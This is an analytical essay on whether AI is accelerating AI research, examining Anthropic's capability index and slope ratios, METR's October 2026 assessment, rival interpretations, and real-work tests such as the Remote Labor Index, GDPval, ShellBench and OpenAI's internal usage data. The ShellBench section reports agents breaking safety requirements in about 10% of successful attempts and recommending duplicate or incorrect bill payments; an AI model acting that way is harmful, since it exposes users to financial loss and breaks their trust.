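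Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a measurement of the overall pace of progress as a first check. Anthropic reasoned that if general progress has not sped up, AI can't be speeding it up. That is reasonable unless some other input, such as computing power, slows down at the same time and hides the effect. If progress has sped up, the measurement doesn't show why.

Anthropic built its own version of Epoch AI's index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It treated each configuration of a model as a separate model and kept the one with the highest score. It then dropped every model that did not advance Anthropic's own frontier and fitted a line with one break. It computed the slope ratio, which is the later slope divided by the earlier one, with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and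 got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

Nearly all of that range comes from the later segment. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose by 15.7 before and 67.4 after, but the later segment then contains only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months apart. A slope through two releases depends on the release schedule as much as on the research. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, the later slope would have halved and the ratio would have been about 2.1.

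To check the result, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, to get error bars. It also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. Finally, it ran a walk-forward analysis, which refits the entire index at each past release date using only the data available then. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the newest model, so every release might look like a break from the trend when it comes out. The walk-forward analysis shows whether Mythos Preview's departure from the trend was unusual compared with how earlier releases looked at the time.

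The company concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to lie above the old trend, with large error bars, and that the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and method. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. The 80% refits don't resolve this uncertainty, because if most of the benchmarks favour one kind of work, most of a random 80% of them will too.

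Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model did not cross the threshold, and gave four reasons why the bend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI:

1. Interviews with the people involved traced the identifiable gains to human research, done without much help from the weaker models of the time.
2. The slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it shows nothing about what this model will contribute to its successors.
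3. Staff reported being about four times as productive with the model, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
4. Staff had claimed several large research contributions by the model in its first weeks, and each turned out smaller or different when the company followed it up.

The first reason is the most direct, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic withheld the details as sensitive. The second is correct, but if a model's effect shows up only in later models, the index can't confirm that the model crossed the line until the company has used it for months. The fourth has a selection bias, as Anthropic pointed out, because the company followed up only on positive claims and would have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

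The decision relied mostly on Anthropic's experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing the company's senior researchers. A survey of 18 staff supported this view. Anthropic said it held its conclusion on Mythos Preview with less confidence than for any earlier model. A month later, in a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to a similar survey because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

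### The index after April

Anthropic's next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, placed that model about 1 point above the line through the company's frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line. Progress within the Opus family had therefore continued at the old pace. But the slope ratio included only frontier models, and Opus 4.7 did not qualify because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. The ratio therefore left out this evidence of a steady pace.

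In August Anthropic's public risk report said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk. METR, which could read the private version, calculated a ratio of 1.97 from the company's figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private report put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. The public statement was true of the central estimate but didn't indicate how close that estimate was to 2. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

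The ratios in the autumn cards were lower than the highest ones from April. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The lower ratios do not show that progress had slowed since April. One of the late segments in April held only two models, and a single large jump has less influence on the slope when the segment includes more releases.

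### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure the pace from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training, computing power and headcount.

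METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged overall that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

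Part of that number comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that METR gave them as the reason its estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. Including them gives a more current picture of what the company can build, but they have no release dates, so an analyst has to date them some other way. If the analyst dated the old versions by their release and the newest by the end of its training, two months before it would have gone on sale, a year's gain would appear to take ten months and the estimated rate of progress would be a fifth too high.

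Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. Most of these analyses gave results near 2, according to 80,000 Hours. But the lowest figure is well below the bottom of the 95% interval, so an analyst's choices can move the result beyond the range of statistical error.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

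In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not take part in the study, works through the steps from a faster researcher to faster progress. These steps show why that share is hard to estimate.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve by much more than twice as fast to double the total. For example, if each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms must now supply 1.5 of a total of 2, which is three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
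2. Better algorithms need both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra arrives at roughly ten times, and calls the figure very uncertain.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and in April Anthropic had estimated that doubling the rate of progress would require an uplift of around 40-fold. If the effect on progress follows a simple power law, a 12-fold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of 2.1 under Cotra's estimate and 1.6 under Anthropic's. So even if the productivity figure were settled, the share of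 progress due to AI would remain uncertain.

Readers can't resolve this from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

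According to 80,000 Hours, the company said in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold, and within weeks it said in another filing that it had crossed it.

### A jump, a late arrival or a lasting speed-up

According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models also fits a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

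Rough arithmetic suggests these readings are plausible. On METR's fit, the index now rises by about 29 points a year, up from about 15, so it gained about 14 more points in the past year than it would have at the old pace. If the slope rose to 1.4 times its old value, that explains about 6 of those points and leaves a jump of about 8. If it rose to 1.63 times, the jump is about 4. In April, Anthropic measured Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above trend, which is between these two estimates, though it used an earlier fit of the index.

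METR's finding about compute does not exclude a jump, because training compute can grow at a steady average rate even if a developer trains several versions in runs of similar size and then one in a much larger run. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. This is fair to METR, but it means outsiders can check only the weakest part of the argument.

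The estimated rate may also depend on whether the analyst tracks the whole industry or a single developer. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argued after METR's report that the industry's speed-up of 2024 was really a speed-up of OpenAI's models, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no break that year, but in late 2025 their slope also rose suddenly to about twice its old value. If coding agents had added a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should have reached four times its original pace, and it has not. Perhaps Anthropic's models sped up later because the company adopted large-scale training for reasoning a year after OpenAI did.

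This is a serious alternative, and METR's own results don't rule it out. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been partly catching up after what looked like unusually slow growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

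If Anthropic's faster progress came from a late, one-time change in training method, its models should now follow a steeper straight line. If AI systems are instead speeding up their own development, the slope should keep rising, and OpenAI's models should show a second break in trend even though they have already had their gain from reasoning. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, but a few months of data can't settle which explanation is right, given how often Ho and colleagues' procedure raised false alarms.

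### When the purpose of the versions changes

A steeper slope can also come from a change of focus. Anthropic has put more effort into coding and business tasks since 2025, and its index relies on the benchmarks it tracks internally, which have probably shifted toward those tasks too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had no clear explanation for why Anthropic's index differed from Epoch AI's. His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's.

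Suppose a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year in coding and 10 in everything else. The developer then moves effort into coding, and the gains become 18 and 8. The slope of a combined index depends on how much coding counts:

| Weight of coding | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |

A change in the benchmarks can create a break in the trend even if the models' progress is steady. For example, coding scores might rise by 14 points every year and all other scores by 8. If coding makes up 20% of the benchmarks that early versions took and 80% of those that later versions took, the index rises by 9.2 points a year at first and by 12.8 later, about 1.4 times as fast.

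Some evidence weighs against reading the whole acceleration this way. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's break also appears in Epoch AI's public index, and that index probably leans less towards coding. METR listed the AECI's focus on verifiable tasks as one reason its estimate might be too high, but also gave reasons it might be too low.

To separate focus from general progress, a tester would give up the single index and measure several kinds of work side by side:

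1. Choose a fixed set of benchmarks for each kind of work, including kinds the developer has not emphasised, such as conversation, image questions and writing. The items should be new or secret, and hard enough that no version comes near 100%.
2. Run every version from before and after the suspected break on all of them, with the same budgets.
3. Fix the date of the break in advance, from the combined index or from a known event, and fit a broken line for each kind of work.
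4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one for each. The units cancel, so the ratios are comparable even though a point of coding and a point of conversation are not.

If progress has sped up in general, the ratios should all be above 1 and of similar size. In the first example, focus alone would give ratios of 1.8 for coding and 0.8 for the rest. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software don't work for this comparison, because Epoch AI rescales them to match its general index.

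AI systems may well speed up research on coding more than research on conversation, because a program can check code automatically. A high ratio for coding alone would be consistent with a real speed-up caused by AI, but confined to certain work. The ratios would be noisy, because each line would be fitted to only the few versions that testers can still run. Progress in any skill would also seem to slow as scores neared the benchmark's maximum.

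METR noted that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, which is what a shift of focus towards coding would produce. But over the same period AI systems proved famous problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so the benchmarks may not measure much of the progress on the hardest problems. A more direct check would use the figures Anthropic gave METR for training compute in many separate domains. A rise in coding's share around October 2025 would show how much of the effort had moved. Outsiders can't make that check until Anthropic publishes the figures.

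## Checking test scores against real work

According to Second Thoughts, language models had outscored people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. The scores were accurate, but they showed almost nothing about what people could do with the models.

Psychologists call the missing property criterion validity. A test has it if its scores predict an outcome outside the test that people care about, called the criterion. An exam for trainee pilots has criterion validity if those with higher marks later fly better. For an AI system, the criterion might be whether a client accepts the work.

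Researchers usually measure criterion validity by the correlation between score and outcome. That correlation can mislead when the test takers are successive versions. Suppose four versions score 40, 55, 70 and 85 on a test and complete 10%, 20%, 30% and 31% of the jobs a company gives them. The correlation is 0.96, but the last 15-point gain brought only one more finished job in a hundred. An analyst therefore has to compare each gain in score with the gain in jobs completed.

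Real jobs are also a check on trends built from the tests that developers choose to report. When a developer shifts from chat to coding, it tends to report different tests, but the jobs that clients paid for in a given year stay the same.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) consists of 240 projects, most of them from freelancers' past paid work, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project has a brief, the input files and the result that the freelancer delivered. An agent gets the brief and the files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its result as finished work at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects that pass.

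Manus, the best agent at launch, scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. That rise is too large to be chance, but exactly how to interpret it depends on whether the projects, judges and agent set-up stayed the same.

The set-ups differed. Manus is a complete agent product with its own scaffold, whereas Anthropic ran its own model at a chosen effort setting, so part of the rise may come from better software around the model.

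The index probably still has 240 projects, because each reported score matches a whole number of projects out of 240. The 2.5% score is 6 projects, the 21.3% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.5 is 51, and 41.3% is 99. Only about a quarter of percentages with one decimal place match a whole number out of 240, so both of the 2026 scores would do so by chance about once in 17 cases. The match can't show that these are the same 240 projects.

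The judging is harder to compare. In 2025 nearly every result failed, and judges agree easily about failures. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of results would agree 95% of the time, but only 52% of the time if each passed a random 41.3%. High agreement among judges in 2025 is therefore little evidence that they would agree now, when many results are close to the freelancer's standard. As with a replaced AI grader, today's judges could re-mark a sample of the old results, if those still exist.

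The "16-fold" figure also depends heavily on the six projects Manus passed. If Manus had passed four or eight, the multiple would have been 25 or 12. The comparison between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is more reliable because both scores appear in one table from one company, and the newer model passed 48 more projects.

Developers now print the index in their launch announcements, so they have a reason to train for it. The projects will stay the same, but they may not stay independent of developers' aims.

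### Two tests of professional work that disagreed

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, uses tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own work. Other professionals then compared a model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

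In results published about a month apart, the top score was nearly 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on the test of freelance projects. GDPval tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, and a typical one takes an expert a working day. The freelance projects include a lot of design and video work, and many take much longer. "Real work" is therefore too broad to be a single criterion, and a buyer should choose the test whose jobs are most like their own.

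GDPval scores are also approaching the maximum. The second rise was about half as large as the first in percentage points (12 against 23), but about 70% as large in log-odds (0.70 against 0.99).

### Everyday tasks and the software around the agent

UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes ShellBench, a newer benchmark that takes its tasks from what people already ask AI agents to do. Its makers, including the OpenClaw Foundation, Hugging Face and the University of California, Berkeley, drew on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. The tasks involve emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts, and each agent tries every task three times.

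Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded on all three tries in fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result broke at least one safety requirement, so a test that checked only the result would have counted them as successes. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.

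The ranking depended on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a scaffold called Pi and lost to it in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The model usually mattered more than the scaffold, but the scaffold mattered more for the stronger models. If that continues, a chart that uses the same scaffold for every version will become less fair to the newest ones.

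ShellBench reflects what people ask of agents in 2026. As agents improve, people will ask for other things, so a later edition would have a different mix of tasks.

### Work that no program can mark

All of these tests rely on people, or on rules people wrote for a specific task, to recognise a good result. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested judgement itself.

According to Newsroom America, models in one task had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

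The evaluation task has unusually good criterion validity for METR, because METR designs evaluations itself and the judges would have been the users. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably that bar is lower than "useful", since otherwise the two results would contradict each other.

Labels like these can be ranked, but the distances between them are unknown, so nobody can fit a doubling time to them. Researchers' standards may also rise as they read better designs every few months. METR could guard against this by mixing designs from older models and from people into each new batch and hiding who made them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

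On tasks that a program can check, by contrast, growth stayed exponential. One plausible reason is that developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can recognise success. Epoch AI noted the same limit on its finding that progress has accelerated. The three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers had aimed for gains. The fourth, a test of unusual machine learning tasks without outside tools, had not been a focus of recent training. Its record before reasoning models was also short, so an acceleration there could have gone unnoticed.

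### Usage data from inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can see directly how well agents do real work, because their own researchers give agents real work every day. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the companies' figures to argue that the well-known charts badly mislead people about AI's current abilities and future growth.

Naam compares the lengths of tasks that AI agents complete with 80% success. Inside Google, agents reach that rate on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes. For OpenAI, he gives 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He estimates the task lengths implied by benchmarks using a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on Epoch AI's index doubles METR's 80% time horizon. The benchmark estimates are roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as the first two figures.

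Naam concedes that exponential growth soon closes such gaps. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about a year and a half if time horizons double every 3.6 months. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. That claim is based only on OpenAI's data, since Google published figures for only one period.

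The OpenAI data come from two editions of one report. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in November with a longer series and an updated method. The first two rows below are from the November edition. The other two come from placing each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points:

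| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the task length grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. At 80%, it grew only about 30%. The last row is a rough extrapolation, because it lies far below the shorter band, but it fits Naam's account of slow growth. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on the success rate he chose. At 50%, real work lagged behind the benchmark trend by much less, and progress was still fast.

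### Whether the two measures have the same target

METR's benchmark uses newcomers' times, and Naam acknowledges that an expert may be up to ten times faster. The companies' estimates may instead describe researchers who know their own systems. In that case, the gaps between the benchmark and the usage data could shrink to, at best, about 3-fold at OpenAI and 4-fold at Google, or six to seven months of progress.

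They also differ in what counts as success. A program scores METR's tasks, but a researcher's request may be vague, depend on other work or change along the way, as Lee notes about workplaces in general. The November headline figures count tasks that agents complete on their own. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one short correction during a day's work fails a strict standard of autonomy, but it may still save the researcher most of the day.

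This also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes human direction, while the 35% success rate on much shorter tasks was measured without it.

Many people who made the charts never said that test scores were the same as performance on real work. When METR introduced its trend in March 2025, it wrote that models could not reliably handle even fairly simple remote assistant work, and that it was unclear how the rapid gains corresponded to real-world impact. Naam credits METR and *AI 2027* with warning of a gap.

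Naam is right that a 9-hour benchmark horizon doesn't justify handing a model 9 hours of research. The usage data are closer to the outcome that matters for that decision. But they don't refute the benchmark trend as a measure of what models can do on well-specified tasks, and they are worse for comparing versions because no one holds the tasks fixed.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The effect could be large because success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*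 also reports a 43% success rate for building research infrastructure.

Suppose researchers make only two kinds of request, and the model succeeds at 79% of monitoring requests and 43% of infrastructure requests. If monitoring grows from 10% of requests to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 46.6% to 57.4% with no change in the model. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September edition shows notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August. It also shows researchers delegating more high-level and longer work, which would push success rates down. OpenAI could separate these effects from changes in the model by publishing success rates for each kind and length of task and weighting them by a fixed mix of use.

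The September success rates also share a weakness with benchmarks, because they cover only work whose result could be established. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge each session and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If the unclear cases are mostly judgement calls, the rates leave out the kind of work on which METR found models weakest.

### Productivity trials without a control group

A randomised trial seems to avoid these problems, because chance decides who uses AI. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it, although they believed it had made them faster.

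METR then began a larger trial and announced in February 2026 that it would change the design. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. The trial was losing the people and the tasks for which AI helped most, so it probably understated the benefit.

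The bias grows as models improve, which makes it especially harmful to a trend. Suppose half of a developer's tasks gain little from AI and half gain a lot, and all take equally long without it:

| | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the first half | 10% | 20% |
| Time saved on the second half | 30% | 60% |
| True average | 20% | 40% |
| Tasks the developer submits | all | first half only |
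| Saving the trial measures | 20% | 20% |

The benefit has doubled, but the trial shows no change because the set of tasks in it has changed. The random draw still works for those tasks.

METR has since explored other methods, such as automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents. Surveys can also compare versions by their value at work. In an internal OpenAI poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. However, the respondents were the company's own staff, and the poll can't show how large the difference is.

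METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that deals with both causes of the bias. All participants worked on the same task, so they couldn't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Each was randomly assigned one of two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script that trains an existing AI model further run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

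This is close to an ideal comparison of two versions in use, because the task, the human time and the measure of success are the same for both. Unlike the old trial, it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, of a kind at which METR had already found Opus 4.6 unusually strong, so the gain from switching to Fable 5 may be quite different on other tasks. To measure a trend, METR would need to repeat the trial with several kinds of research work and compare each new model with an older one while the older one is still available.
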